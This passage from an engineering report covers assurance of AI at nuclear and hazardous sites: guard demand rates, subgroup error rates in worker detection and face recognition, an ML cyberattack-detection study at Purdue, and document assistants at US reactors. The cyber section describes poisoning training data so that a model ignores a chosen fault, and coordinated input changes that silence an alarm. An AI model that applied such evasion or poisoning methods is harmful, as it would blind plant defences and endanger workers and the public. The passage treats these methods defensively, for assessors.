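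Independence is harder to calculate. To limit common cause failures, the guard and the shutdown system should share as few sensors, computers, power supplies and valves as possible with the AI and with each other. At Yokkaichi, the AI's commands pass through Yokogawa's main control system, which also contains interlocks. A fault in that system might affect both the commands and the interlocks, so an assessor would want to know which protections work without it. The companies' accounts do not include this information.

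### Does the model's quality still matter?

Examining the model seems unnecessary if independent equipment stops every dangerous action. The Japanese council comes close to this position when it lets independent protection reduce the risk level to 0. This reasoning works well when the equipment covers every hazard the model could cause and rarely has to act.

But protection sometimes fails, so the risk depends on how often the plant needs it:

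accidents per year = demands per year × probability that protection fails on demand

Suppose a shutdown system fails once in 1,000 demands. If manual operation causes one demand every ten years, an accident happens about once in 10,000 years. If an AI causes one demand a month, an accident happens about once in 83 years, even though the shutdown system is equally reliable. Functional safety standards also rate a function that has to act more than once a year by its failures per hour instead of per demand, so a certificate based on rare demands would no longer apply.

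The licensee therefore needs evidence of how often the limits or interlocks will have to correct the AI. If these demands occur at random, a period of t years without one supports a claim, at 95% confidence, that the rate is below 3/t per year. Four years without a demand would support a rate below 0.75 a year, and supporting a rate below one in ten years would take 30 years without one. The reports from Yokkaichi do not establish even the four-year figure, because they give only "no model-related problems" and not how often the limits or interlocks acted. Engineers would learn more from a log of near misses than from waiting for a shutdown. For instance, if the level had never gone above 58% in four years, they could estimate how unlikely 83% was, though they would have to assume that future disturbances resemble past ones.

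Some hazards also build up while every reading stays within its limits. For example, a valve that lasts for a million movements would wear out in about 28 years if an operator moved it every 15 minutes, but in less than two if an AI moved it every minute. A guard that checks each movement separately would accept all of them. If the shutdown system relies on that valve too, the AI is gradually wearing out its own safeguard. Engineers could limit the number of movements per day, but only if they had thought of the hazard. This is a good reason to follow Adelard's advice and analyse the hazards of the whole system before concentrating on the AI component.

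A guard also needs a safe state to which it can move the plant. Operators can usually stop heating a distillation column, although a shutdown costs money and restarting brings its own risks. An aircraft cannot stop in mid-air. A large nuclear reactor still produces around 200 megawatts of heat just after the chain reaction stops, and more than 10 megawatts a day later, so it still needs controlled cooling.

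Even a robot may have no ideal safe state. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) describes a "safety wrapper" for a robot that patrols four points in a nuclear store and measures radiation. The wrapper is a small conventional controller with two thresholds. Above the lower one, the robot slows down but continues its route. Above the higher one, it stops and waits for retrieval. In both cases it ignores operator commands, to prevent unsafe overrides.

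Such a wrapper has so few states that a computer can check all of them. This is much easier than proving properties of a neural network, and is a strong reason to put safety rules in a wrapper. Abeywickrama and colleagues used one program to check the wrapper's logic over every sequence of events possible in their model of the robot, and another to calculate the probabilities of different mission outcomes. When the second program's results change, their software automatically updates the matching part of the safety argument.

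The proof does not show that the rules are right. A robot that stops above the higher threshold stays in a radiation hot spot. If the dose rate there is 10 grays an hour and the robot's electronics survive 100 grays, staff have ten hours to retrieve it, possibly by going in themselves. Driving back the way it came might be safer, but the wrapper would ignore an operator's command to do that. A licensee would have to compare the two responses for the particular store before relying on the proof.

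### China's proposal for a reactor

In July 2026, the Chinese Academy of Sciences presented a much more ambitious plan, the Accelerator-Driven Advanced Nuclear Energy System (ADANES). *Can an AI Black Box Be Trusted to Run a Nuclear Reactor?* (Zaremba, 2026) quotes a China Daily report that the plan has five layers of AI: shared data, models of the physics, control of physical equipment, coordination of AI agents, and "continuous evolution". The layers would cover the plant's whole life, from design to maintenance. ADANES is still a proposal, and China is developing a national platform to test the engineering.

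An accelerator-driven reactor could make one part of the safety case easier, because its fuel cannot sustain a chain reaction by itself and needs a particle beam to supply the missing neutrons. A simple device that cuts the beam would stop the reaction whatever the AI was doing. Cutting the beam would not remove the remaining heat, so the cooling would also need protection that works without the AI.

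The fifth layer could be the hardest to approve. If "continuous evolution" means that models keep learning during operation, how often the guards have to intervene could change after every update, and years of good operation would be weak evidence about the next version. Zaremba also points out that the opacity of today's language models conflicts with the transparency that nuclear safety requires. Guards could reduce the need to understand the models, but the developers would first have to list the hazards that each layer could cause, including those from several AI agents acting at once.

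## Cameras that recognise and protect workers: unequal errors and skewed data

The guards in a chemical plant check quantities such as the level of liquid in a column. A guard that stops a robot arm when somebody walks too close must first detect the person, usually with a camera and a trained model, and it may detect some people less reliably than others. Hazardous sites could also use models to recognise faces at gates or to judge whether staff are reliable and fit for duty. Adelard lists access control and intrusion detection among the possible nuclear uses of computer vision.

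Errors in these systems can treat people unfairly, put somebody in physical danger, or both.

| Use | Unfair treatment | Physical hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Face recognition at a gate | The gate turns some staff away more often | An intruder gets in, or an operator cannot reach the controls |
| Detection of people near machinery | Some workers cause more false stops and get the blame | The machine keeps moving towards a worker |
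| Screening for reliability or fitness | A fit person loses shifts or a job | An unfit person stays on duty |

The two harms can fall on different people. When screening wrongly clears an unfit crane driver, for example, the driver keeps the shift and the people under the crane are put at risk.

### What a 98% detection rate can hide

Suppose a camera system detects 99% of encounters with most workers. For the remaining 5% of workers, perhaps because they are short, use a wheelchair or wear dark overalls, it detects only 80%. If everybody passes the machine equally often, the overall rate is:

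0.95 × 0.99 + 0.05 × 0.80 = 0.9805, or about 98%

In 10,000 encounters, the system misses 95 of the 9,500 involving the larger group of workers and 100 of the 500 involving the smaller group. The smaller group makes up 5% of the workforce but accounts for more than half of the misses, and each of its workers is 20 times as likely to be missed in any one encounter. A supplier could truthfully advertise 98% detection overall, although the rate for the smaller group is only 80%.

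The same arithmetic applies to plant records. A reactor spends most of its time at steady power, so most recorded faults will come from that state. If 99.5% of the faults in a test set come from steady power, a model that finds 99% of them and none of the faults during start-up still finds 98.5% of all the faults. Maintenance skews the records further, because staff replace worn parts before they fail, so few recordings run to a breakdown.

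Adelard advises that training data should contain each type of case in the same proportion as the task does. Such data will contain hardly any start-up faults, so testers have to add rare cases deliberately and report them separately. The remedy for both data bias and group bias is therefore to report results by subgroup, with confidence limits for each.

### How little a small group can show

Here is how the camera system might do in a test with 1,000 different people:

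| Group | Detected | Rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most workers | 940 of 950 | 98.9% | 98.1% to 99.5% |
| Smaller group | 40 of 50 | 80% | 66% to 90% |
| Everybody | 980 of 1,000 | 98% | 96.9% to 98.8% |

A test with 50 people can reveal a gap this large but cannot rule out a gap altogether. Even if the system had detected all 50, the formula used for weld defects would support a claim of only about 94% detection. With ten people and no misses, that figure falls to 74%. As with the cracks, repeated photographs of one person do not count as separate trials.

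Testing many subgroups can produce false alarms. If a tester checks 20 independent subgroups, and each has a 5% chance of showing a problem when none exists, there is a 64% chance that at least one will. The tester should choose the subgroups beforehand, based on who might be harder to detect, and retest any suspicious result on new data, so that a supplier can't dismiss every bad result as chance.

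A site with only two wheelchair users on its staff cannot produce good statistics about them as a group. The licensee could recruit volunteers from elsewhere, or stop relying on the camera, for example by installing a fence with an interlocked gate that stops the machine no matter who opens it.

### Face recognition at the gate

The best figures on group bias come from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which tests face-recognition algorithms that developers submit. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) describes a test in which each algorithm searches a database of about 350,000 adults. NIST divides people into eight groups by sex and four regions of birth, using country of birth as a stand-in for ethnicity. A false positive occurs when the algorithm matches someone who is not in the database to someone who is.

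In his talk *Face Recognition*, NIST's Patrick Grother (2026) explains that NIST sets each algorithm's threshold so that about one in 500 searches of East European women gives a false positive. In one of NIST's examples, the rate for East Asian women was about 200 times as high, which means false positives in about 40% of searches. In another, the rate for West African women was about 19 times as high, and in a third, no group's rate was more than three times as high.

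The database contains 3.4 times as many East Asian women as East European women, which gives an algorithm more chances to confuse one East Asian woman with another, but this explains only a small part of the 200-fold difference. The database contains far fewer West African women, so the 19-fold figure probably understates the gap. With equal numbers, the gap might be about 50-fold, assuming that false positives rise in proportion to a group's size and occur mostly within the group. The second assumption fits NIST's finding that algorithms generally confuse people from the same group at least ten times as often as people from different groups. NIST warns against applying these rates to other databases.

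Comparing two photographs at a time avoids the effect of the database. Grother gives results for one algorithm from March 2023, with the same threshold for everybody. It wrongly matched about 1 in 16,000 pairs of Polish men aged 20 to 35, 1 in 200 pairs of Kenyan women aged 20 or under, and 1 in 72 pairs of Nigerian women over 65. Many algorithms search a database by making such comparisons one by one. The chance of at least one false match is then:

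1 − (1 − false match rate)ᴺ

where N is the number of people in the database. Suppose a site has enrolled 500 young Polish men and ten young Kenyan women. An intruder from the first group has about a 3% chance of matching one of the 500. An intruder from the second has about a 5% chance of matching one of only ten.

The site can avoid most of this by asking for a badge first and comparing the face only with the badge holder's photograph. An intruder then needs a stolen badge and a false match with that one photograph, rather than with any of hundreds. False match rates still differ between groups, but an intruder's chance of a match no longer grows with the number of photographs on file.

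The Security Industry Association's *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* argues that large ratios can make small errors look alarming. In one example, the false match rate for Black women was ten times the rate for white men, but still only 0.1%. The argument is fair for a gate that compares a worker's face with the photo linked to their badge, but poor for one that searches everyone enrolled, because 500 comparisons at 0.1% each give about a 39% chance of at least one false match.

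### Has the gap closed since 2019?

An early study, *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019), covered people from 24 countries and, according to NIST, tested nearly 200 algorithms on more than 18 million images. False matches were more common among women, East Asians, Africans, older people and the very young. A summary reposted by Explore AI Ethics (2019) put the difference between countries at up to 100-fold. In 2022, NIST described the gaps in missed matches as small when people cooperate with the camera, but the gaps in false matches as "massive".

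Overall accuracy has improved since then. Grother reports broad, lasting gains in one developer's algorithms between 2017 and 2026. In March 2026, an algorithm just above the middle of NIST's ranking missed 1.08% of true matches when set to allow one false match in a million, according to Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*.

The gaps in false matches have not closed in the same way, as the 200-fold example shows. NIST's tests from different years use different groups and thresholds, so we cannot tell from these figures whether the typical gap has grown or shrunk. The spread between products matters more to a licensee. One algorithm had a 200-fold gap and another a gap of at most threefold, so general claims that face recognition is biased, or that it is now fair, are poor guides to the system at a particular gate.

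The causes also differ by type of error. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* links missed matches mainly to poor photographs. Poor lighting leaves dark skin underexposed, and a camera at a fixed height photographs very tall or short people at an angle. A licensee can correct both with a better lamp and an adjustable mount. False matches occur even with excellent photographs, and one possible cause is that the training data included too few people from some groups. Grother notes that some Chinese algorithms have low false match rates on Chinese faces, which fits that explanation.

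NIST's search photographs resemble visa pictures, with good lighting, the subject facing the camera and no glasses, but workers arrive at a gate in hard hats or safety glasses, sometimes in the rain. Grother shows that both kinds of error can rise as a face turns away from the camera, so adjusting the threshold cannot fully make up for a bad camera position. The licensee should repeat the test at its own gate, with people dressed for work.

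### Who does the machine fail to see?

None of these rates apply to person detection. A face-recognition algorithm has to tell two people apart, whereas a detector near a robot arm only has to detect that somebody is there. Both could share some causes of error, such as poor exposure and camera height, but posture, clothing and background affect a detector much more. An overall detection rate, like those Zimmermann and colleagues reported for their person detector, does not show which people the detector missed.

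A useful trial has to separate the effect of the person from the effect of the clothing. If all the dark-skinned volunteers wear dark overalls, nobody can tell whether skin tone or clothing caused the misses. Suppose 60 volunteers each walk past the machine in three outfits, under two levels of light, once upright and once crouching. That makes 720 passes, and every volunteer appears in every condition.

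The test still involves only 60 people. If the system detects all 60 when they crouch in dark overalls under the weaker light, the result supports a claim of about 95% detection for similar people in that condition. If only 15 of the volunteers are under 160 centimetres tall, the result supports a claim of only about 82% for that group. The licensee could recruit more people for the conditions that seem hardest, instead of testing everybody in every condition.

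Testers should count encounters rather than video frames. Missing a person in one frame does no harm if the model finds them in the next and the machine still has time to stop. But a model that misses a crouching worker for three seconds may miss 30 frames in a row, which would hardly affect a score averaged over a long video.

### Screening staff with skewed records

A fitness-for-duty model might use shift patterns, absence records and past test results to suggest whom to check. Suppose 2% of staff on each shift arrive unfit for work. Supervisors test half of the night staff but only a tenth of the day staff. If the tests are accurate, 1% of night staff and 0.2% of day staff will have a failed test on record.

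A model that treats untested people as fit will rate night workers as five times as risky as day workers. This is unfair to night workers, and if one ethnic group works more nights, the model will select its members for checks more often, even without data on ethnicity. It will also direct checks away from the day shift, where most unfit staff already go undetected, so the hazard there will remain.

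Testing the model on more of the same records would only confirm the pattern. The licensee needs results from people it selected at random, regardless of what the model or their supervisors thought of them. If 2% of people are unfit, 500 random tests would find about ten of them, which is enough for a rough estimate of the overall rate but far too few to show how often the model misses unfit people in each group. A cautious licensee would use such a model only to prompt extra checks, and would keep the random tests and leave the decision to a person.

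### What the assessor should ask for

| Question | Weak answer | Better answer |
|---|---|---|
| Where did the data come from? | "50,000 images of people" | The number of different people, with the sites, cameras and dates |
| Who labelled it? | "Trained staff" | Two independent labellers, with a record of where they disagreed |
| Whom and what does it cover? | "A diverse workforce" | Counts by body size, skin tone, clothing, posture and lighting, with gaps listed |
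| How often does it fail? | "98% accurate" | Misses and false alarms for each subgroup, with confidence limits |
| What can an individual do about an error? | "Contact the supplier" | A named person on site who can overrule the system, within a set time |

Labelling errors can hide a model's errors. If the labeller overlooks somebody crouching in shadow and the model does too, the test counts the miss as a correct result. In a staged trial, testers know who was there without relying on the picture. For plant data, inspecting the dismantled pump can provide the same kind of independent check.

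Error rates also depend on the threshold, so the licensee should report them at the threshold it will use. Britain's National Physical Laboratory (NPL, 2025) tested a face-search algorithm and broke down the results by demographic group and threshold. Collecting such data about a licensee's own staff raises a privacy problem, because a table with only one or two people in a subgroup may identify them. Volunteers from outside the site can also help reduce this risk.

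An appeal has to be fast enough for the decision it challenges. A worker at a gate needs an answer in minutes, and somebody suspended after screening needs to see the records behind the decision and correct them. Grother reports that algorithms are far better than people at comparing strangers' faces, especially people who are tired or hurried, although people may do better with faces they know well. A security officer can therefore vouch for a colleague of ten years, but should check a new contractor's identity some other way.

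ONR investigates workplace concerns about AI and accepts anonymous whistleblowing about wrongdoing in the areas it regulates. Neither process would get a worker through a gate on the morning the system refused them, so the licensee has to provide its own way to appeal. It should also log appeals, because several from one group may be the first sign of a problem. Where cameras are used to stop machinery, an appeal after an injury is too late, so workers need an easy way to report that a machine was slow to stop for them.

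### Does fairness belong in an engineering approval?

One objection is that safety engineers should stick to safety and leave discrimination to employment law. ONR took a position close to this in 2024, when it wrote that it did not expect AI in nuclear safety or security functions to be able to discriminate unfairly against individuals, but that it would monitor this and revisit its position if appropriate.

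ONR's position is surely right for a model that monitors pump bearings. It is harder to defend for gates, because access control is a security function and some algorithms make far more errors for some groups than for others. Another quick and reliable way in might prevent those errors from leading to unfair treatment, but somebody has to check that it exists and works.

For person detection, the objection fails on engineering grounds alone. An employer's duty to reduce risk covers workers whom a camera detects badly, and ONR's risk levels for radiation accidents apply to any one person rather than to an average. An assessor can use detection rates by body size or skin tone to find out who might get hurt. Screening is a more mixed case because its missed cases belong in the safety argument, but the fairness of a dismissal is mostly a matter for employment law.

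There is also a risk that a licensee makes the site more dangerous by pursuing equal error rates. The table uses the same 10,000 encounters to show invented results for two possible changes.

| Option | Detection, most workers | Detection, smaller group | Total misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| System as tested | 99% | 80% | 195 |
| Weaken detection until the groups match | 80% | 80% | 2,000 |
| Make the system more sensitive for everybody | 99.6% | 92% | 78 |

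A badly written requirement could favour the middle option, the weakened system, which no sensible engineer would choose on purpose. NIST uses a summary measure that divides the worst group's error rate by the geometric mean of all the groups' rates, so a score of 1 means that all groups have the same error rate. The weakened system scores 1. The other two both score about 4.5, even though the more sensitive one misses 60% fewer people than the other. The measure is useful for comparing how evenly algorithms perform across groups, but it does not measure safety.

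A better requirement would be to set a minimum detection rate for every subgroup and have the licensee reduce the remaining misses as far as is reasonably practicable. If the minimum were 90%, only the most sensitive system would pass, and only if the test included enough people from the smaller group to support the claim. The licensee would also have to count false stops, because workers whose machine halts every few minutes may eventually find a way to switch off the camera, leaving everyone unprotected.

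## Recognising cyberattacks on a nuclear system: security of and by AI

An attacker could leave a safety system running but falsify the readings it receives, so that staff see a healthy plant. *Characterizing Nuclear Cybersecurity States Using Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning* (Chatzidakis, Theos and colleagues, 2024), a study for the NRC, tested whether using machine learning to identify the state of a nuclear system during a cyberattack is feasible and useful.

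### A simulated attack on a research reactor

The researchers used PUR-1, a research reactor at Purdue University with fully digital controls. They recorded 67 signals from its operational technology (OT), the computers and devices that monitor and control physical equipment, and 11 from its ordinary computers and network. The normal data cover August 2022 to June 2023.

In the scenario, an operator presses the shutdown button but the reactor keeps running. Nobody disabled the real shutdown system. The researchers took recordings of the reactor at power and changed the button's signal to "pressed", leaving the other readings as they were. They combined this failure with two types of attack:

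- False data injection hides the failure. The researchers replaced up to three console readings with recordings from a normal shutdown, so the reactor seemed to have stopped.
- Denial of service floods a network with traffic. The network normally carried about 30 packets of data a second, and the attacks raised this to 870 or 24,000.

They tried five common algorithms, and the best was a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees. They trained three of these forests, each to answer one question about 20 seconds of data at a time (a "window"). They then tested the forests on events like those in training and on a new attack that flooded the network and falsified different signals.

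| Classifier | Question | Familiar events | New attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant state | Is the plant in an abnormal state? | Missed 6 of 1,252 abnormal windows; no false alarms | Missed 361 of 1,540; no false alarms |
| Network | Is somebody flooding the network? | No errors | No errors, after a correction |
| Falsification | Has somebody falsified the signals? | No errors | Found all 1,541 falsified windows, but also flagged all 5,981 others |

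On the new attack, the plant-state classifier missed 23% of the abnormal windows but was still 98.9% accurate, because 95% of the windows were normal. The F1 score, which counts only correct detections, misses and false alarms, fell from 99.8% to 86.7%. However, a two-minute attack produces about 100 overlapping windows, so a classifier can miss a quarter of them and still detect the attack.

The falsification classifier's F1 score fell to 34%, the same score a program would get by labelling every input as falsified.

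### How much the results support

The near-perfect scores on familiar events are based on fewer independent trials than there are windows, because neighbouring windows share 19 of their 20 seconds and all the falsified readings in the original data came from 13 recorded shutdowns. The three classifiers combined made only two mistakes in about 11,000 windows, but just three of those windows contained falsified signals and none contained flooding. By the weld formula, three successes out of three support a claim of only about 37% detection.

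The first test produced no false alarms in 37,560 normal windows. Even if all those windows were independent, this would only support the claim that fewer than about one in 12,500 causes a false alarm. At one window per second, that still allows about seven false alarms a day.

The study cannot show that a model can distinguish an attack from a malfunction. The researchers created the "malfunction" data by copying the data from the disabled shutdown and changing the label, so the two sets were identical and no model could tell them apart. Chatzidakis and colleagues nevertheless conclude that AI could distinguish cyber events from other events with reasonable performance. The falsification classifier had learned only whether certain readings contradicted the rest.

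The network classifier needed its correction because it had learned to associate a hot processor with normal data. One computer's processor happened to be hotter when the researchers collected the normal data than when they collected the attack data. It was hot again during the new attack, so the classifier labelled everything as normal. The researchers found the cause by examining the random forest's structure, which they could not do with three of the other algorithms. This shows how an explanation can help a designer, although the high test score had hidden the problem until new data exposed it.

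The study supports using machine learning to recognise a few known events on the reactor that supplied the training data. It provides weak evidence about new attacks and none about commercial plants, which have many more signals and possible faults. It also does not compare machine learning with simple rules. Even the weaker flood carried 29 times the normal traffic, and a conventional program could check whether the control rods drop after somebody presses the button. Chatzidakis and colleagues thought fixed thresholds would probably not suit such changeable data, but did not test any.

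### Defending the plant and defending the model

An assessor has to ask both whether the AI helps to detect attacks and whether it gives attackers a new target. The study measured only detection. It assumed that the attacker knew nothing about the AI, even though the classifiers ran in the outermost layer of the network, where the researchers had connected the simulated attacker's computer.

The danger of an attack on the AI depends on what the AI can do. If a classifier receives copies of the data and only displays warnings, someone who takes control of it can mislead staff but cannot move a control rod. If it can shut down the reactor by itself, an attacker could cause shutdowns by fooling it.

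Chatzidakis and colleagues list several ways to attack the model itself.

| Attack | Example | Why ordinary tests may miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Altered inputs | Somebody changes readings on their way to the model | The test data contain no deliberate changes |
| Corrupted training data | Somebody adds misleading records, so the model learns to ignore a certain fault | The model may fail only in conditions the attacker chose |
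| Compromised supplier | A routine update to a software library contains hidden code | The licensee tested the previous version |
| Theft of the model | An attacker copies the model, or works out its behaviour from its outputs | The theft does not change the model's performance |

Theft lets an attacker search for weaknesses in private. According to Chatzidakis and colleagues, models that monitor a plant will probably need frequent retraining. Each retraining gives attackers another opportunity to corrupt the data, so protecting the original training data is not enough.

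### Why random noise is a poor substitute for an attacker

Engineers often test robustness by adding random noise to the inputs. This is reasonable for an ageing sensor, but it shows little about how the system would handle an attacker who chooses each change deliberately.

Consider an invented model that adds up 1,340 readings, the number in one 20-second window of the study's plant data, and raises an alarm if the total score passes a limit. A small error in any reading moves the score up or down by 0.001. During an attack, the score is 0.5 above the limit. If the errors are random, most of them cancel out, and the typical change in the score is:

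√1,340 × 0.001 ≈ 0.037

If somebody chooses every error so that it lowers the score, the change is:

1,340 × 0.001 = 1.34

That is more than enough to silence the alarm, although no individual error is larger than before. A billion tests with random noise would almost certainly not produce a change of even 0.5. Real models are more complicated than a sum, but they too can withstand random changes and still fail when the changes are coordinated.

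Failure rates are also less informative when an attacker chooses the inputs. If a model fails on one input in a million, random testing will make it look very reliable, but an attacker who finds that input can use it every time.

Formal proofs of local robustness cover deliberate changes to the input only up to a stated size. An attacker who controls a data link can make larger changes or replace a reading entirely, as in the Purdue scenario. Protecting the link and comparing the reading with an independent instrument may therefore do more good than making the model less sensitive.

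### The evidence an approval needs

*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* is voluntary guidance that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published in December 2025 with eight other agencies from the United States and six allied countries. It advises operators to understand the risks of AI, check whether they need it at all, govern and test it, and build in oversight and a way for it to fail safely. It also advises that language models almost certainly should not make safety decisions in operational technology.

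A licensee needs provenance records for the data, the model and the software, showing where each came from and who has changed it. CISA recommends asking suppliers where they host their models and requesting a software bill of materials, which lists the components in a product. With this list, a licensee can quickly find out whether a newly discovered flaw affects its plant. The list does not show whether training data has been corrupted, so the licensee also needs records of who could edit the data, and independent checks on a sample of the labels. ONR treats supply-chain security as a continuous duty.

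Control of updates is harder, because safety and security can conflict. CISA advises operators to keep refining models with new plant data, but a safety case is easier to make for a static model, and any new version could contain something harmful. The licensee should therefore install updates only after checking their origin and testing them on a copy of the system, and should keep the last approved version in case it needs to revert. CISA wants suppliers to warn customers if they discover that their AI can give improper advice, and the licensee could make this a requirement in the contract.

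Isolation limits what an attacker can do after taking over the AI. CISA prefers designs that push data out of the control network without giving the AI a permanent way in. A one-way link does this well, but the AI then needs a separate display for its warnings, and falsified readings can still travel out through the link. In practice, basic separation is often missing, which lets attackers get in without having to fool a model. *Cyber experts call on CISA to create mandatory federal OT rules* (Greig, 2026) describes attacks on hundreds of American water systems, many of which had devices exposed to the internet with default passwords or none.

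Independent adversarial testing means paying skilled people who did not build the system to try to defeat it. They should work on a copy of the system and have full access to the model, since a real attacker may have stolen it. They should report how long they spent and what they tried, because "no successful attacks" means little without this. Even a good report has limits. ONR notes that researchers have not yet found suitable ways to assure the safety and security of AI whose failure would have significant consequences, though it sees signs that the design of the surrounding system could make some uses acceptable.

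The plant must also be able to run without the AI. CISA advises setting thresholds for returning to conventional automation or manual control. An attacker may force the plant into this fallback mode, so the plant has to remain safe in that mode for as long as an investigation and repair might take. The IT Nerd (2026), in *New report urges stronger OT security*, cites a SANS Institute survey in which only 15% of respondents said their organisations could fully sustain manual operation for more than 48 hours. Returning to conventional automation should be easier than running a plant by hand.

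CISA's worked example, in which an AI system predicts generator failures 30 days ahead, is less thorough than the agency's general advice. The only risk it lists is that staff might replace equipment too early. A licensee would also have to consider that the system might miss a failure, whether through ordinary error or because of an attack.

Newer guidance covers AI agents, which can plan and carry out actions. In May 2026, CISA (2026) and five partner agencies warned that agents could gain access rights they should not have, behave unexpectedly and make it unclear who is accountable. The agencies recommend introducing agents gradually and reassessing them as threats change, according to ExecutiveGov. A static classifier that can only read data avoids many of these problems.

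### How nuclear cybersecurity rules apply

Unlike the joint guidance, American nuclear cybersecurity rules are binding. The main rule, 10 CFR 73.54, dates from March 2009, according to a timeline by Drake (2026) of Sandia National Laboratories. Pawar, Lawrence and colleagues summarise it as requiring certain digital systems to be protected from attack, with layered defences, incident response and the ability to recover. An AI component installed on one of these systems would presumably need the same protection as other software.

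A draft guide from the US NRC makes licensees solely responsible for managing the effects of cyberattacks on safety, security and emergency preparedness. 10 CFR 73.77 also requires them to notify the NRC of cybersecurity events. A classifier that raised seven false alarms a day would make it harder to decide which events to report.

These rules may soon change. In June 2026, NRC's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026) proposed moving from prescriptive security rules towards performance-based ones, including for cybersecurity. At the same time, NRC released a draft revision of its reactor cybersecurity guide. The proposal was apparently still pending in late October, when NRC finalised a different rule under the same presidential order. *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd* (gHale, 2026) describes that rule as the first major change to reactor regulations finalised under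 the order.

Performance-based rules could make it easier to propose AI for cyber defence, but the licensee would still have to show that the AI performs well enough. Chatzidakis and colleagues point out that there is no agreed basis for deciding what performance is acceptable at a nuclear plant.

Licensees may also have to do more of the checking themselves. In February 2026, NRC staff proposed cutting direct inspection hours in the baseline security programme by about half (Nuclear News, *NRC staff proposes ROP, security inspection overhauls*, 2026). That figure covers the whole programme, so it does not show how much cybersecurity inspection would shrink.

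### How quickly a security assessment ages

The result of a weld test stays valid as long as the welds, the equipment and the model stay the same. A security assessment can become outdated even if nothing at the plant changes, because it also depends on what attackers can do.

Attackers' abilities grew quickly in 2026. Attacking industrial systems used to take specialised knowledge, but experts interviewed in Alspach's *How AI Is Transforming OT Security, Critical Infrastructure Threats* (2026) said that powerful new AI models had dramatically lowered this barrier. OT Cyber Coalition's *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, an industry report from November 2026, warns that attackers are using AI to find flaws and target industrial controllers faster than traditional defences can respond. By December, CISA had published a guide to defending against AI tools that find flaws and break into networks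 at machine speed, according to Industrial Cyber Brief's *CISA warns AI hacking frameworks are speeding up attacks* (2026).

Suppose testers spent 400 hours attacking a system without success. If AI then makes the same search 20 times cheaper, an attacker with the same budget can do the equivalent of 8,000 hours of work. The original test was sound, but it no longer represents a serious attempt. A fixed expiry date for test results would be a crude remedy, because some security claims become outdated much faster than others.

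| Security claim | What could make it outdated | When to review it |
|---|---|---|
| The software has no known serious flaws | Somebody publishes a new flaw | Continuously, using the list of components |
| Skilled testers could not fool the model | Attack tools improve | At short intervals, and after a major advance in AI |
| Nobody can alter an update unnoticed | Somebody breaks the digital signature method | When authorities advise replacing it |
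| The AI cannot send commands to the control network | Somebody changes the connections | After any change to the network |

In December 2026, US officials said that AI companies had disclosed recent discoveries about cryptography, and the National Security Agency wanted a quicker move to quantum-resistant methods, according to a headline from The Record listed in *Cyber Security Headlines, Official Warnings and Threat Levels*. Digital signatures may therefore not stay safe for decades, so licensees should choose equipment whose signature method they can replace.

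The claim about commands stays valid longest if it depends on hardware that physically cannot carry data back into the control network, because even an AI that is better at finding software flaws cannot send a signal through a connection that does not exist. It makes sense to base the most important safety claims on such barriers, and to use claims that go out of date quickly only as extra protection.

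Defenders can use the new AI tools too. A licensee could keep a test copy of its system and attack it with each new generation of tools, which would cost much less than commissioning a full assessment every time.

Fixing a security flaw may take longer than finding it. Reactors often run for 18 to 24 months between refuelling outages, and a licensee that installs security patches only during outages could leave a known flaw open for more than a year. Faster patching is easier to justify if the AI model is static, because engineers can patch the software around the model, replay thousands of recorded inputs and compare the outputs with those from before. If every output is identical, most of the evidence about the model's performance should still apply, and engineers can concentrate their testing on what the patch changed.

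## Language-model assistants in nuclear plants: AI that needs no prior approval

The models in the British sandbox trials are still proposals, but American nuclear plants have been adopting language models, the kind of AI that writes text, without needing a regulator's permission. IEEE Spectrum reported in October 2026 that companies had offered AI to nearly all 94 US reactors that year and that most had accepted, according to long extracts in Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026). According to the article, the two main products work under human oversight and are not used for anything close to running the plant.

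### From one plant to the whole fleet

Diablo Canyon, California's last nuclear power plant, was the first to adopt such an assistant. In November 2024 its operator, Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), announced that it was installing Neutron Enterprise, a document-search tool from the startup Atomic Canyon. The Markup's *For the First Time, Artificial Intelligence is Being Used* (2025) reports that staff at first searched only public regulatory documents, and that PG&E planned to add the plant's own procedures and reports later in 2025. The software runs on computers at the site, so internal documents stay there. PG&E estimated that its staff spend about 15,000 hours a year searching records, roughly the working time of eight people. It called the tool a "copilot" and not a "decision-maker". Atomic Canyon's chief executive, Trey Lauderdale, said there was "no way in hell" he wanted AI running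 a nuclear plant at that point.

Atomic Canyon also built the Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA), which launched in August 2026. World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet* describes one assistant that answers questions from industry standards and technical reports, and another that finds records of past events at other plants. Constellation Energy, which operates 21 reactors, took part in a six-month pilot. According to Axios' *The nuclear industry has a new AI tool* (2026), three industry bodies helped develop and validate NIVA: the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, EPRI and the Nuclear Energy Institute, which represents the industry in Washington.

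Companies have largely chosen for themselves to limit the assistants to documents, and newer tools go further. NIVA's third assistant, still in development at the launch, will write plans for dealing with degraded equipment, according to *Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA) Pilot Project* (Austin, 2026). Nuclearn, a competitor, released a product in July 2026 that combines sensor data with maintenance records to help engineers diagnose alarms, according to a press release reposted in *Nuclearn Launches Equipment AI for Real-Time Alarm Diagnosis and Insight* (Marlin, 2026). *AI at work* (Burkett, 2025) describes how employees at Southern Nuclear have built their own assistants with Microsoft's Copilot and use them in maintenance and operations.

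### How an answer can go wrong

These products use retrieval-augmented generation. A search model converts each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists, and finds the passages whose lists are closest to the question's. A language model then writes an answer from those passages. According to Nuclear Engineering International, NIVA's answers include citations that staff can check. Some errors are easier to catch this way than others.

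| Step | Possible error | Does opening the cited document reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Misses the one report of a similar pump failure | No |
| Search | Finds an old version of a procedure | Only if the reader checks the version |
| Writing | Gives a pressure limit of 80 bar instead of 60 | Yes |
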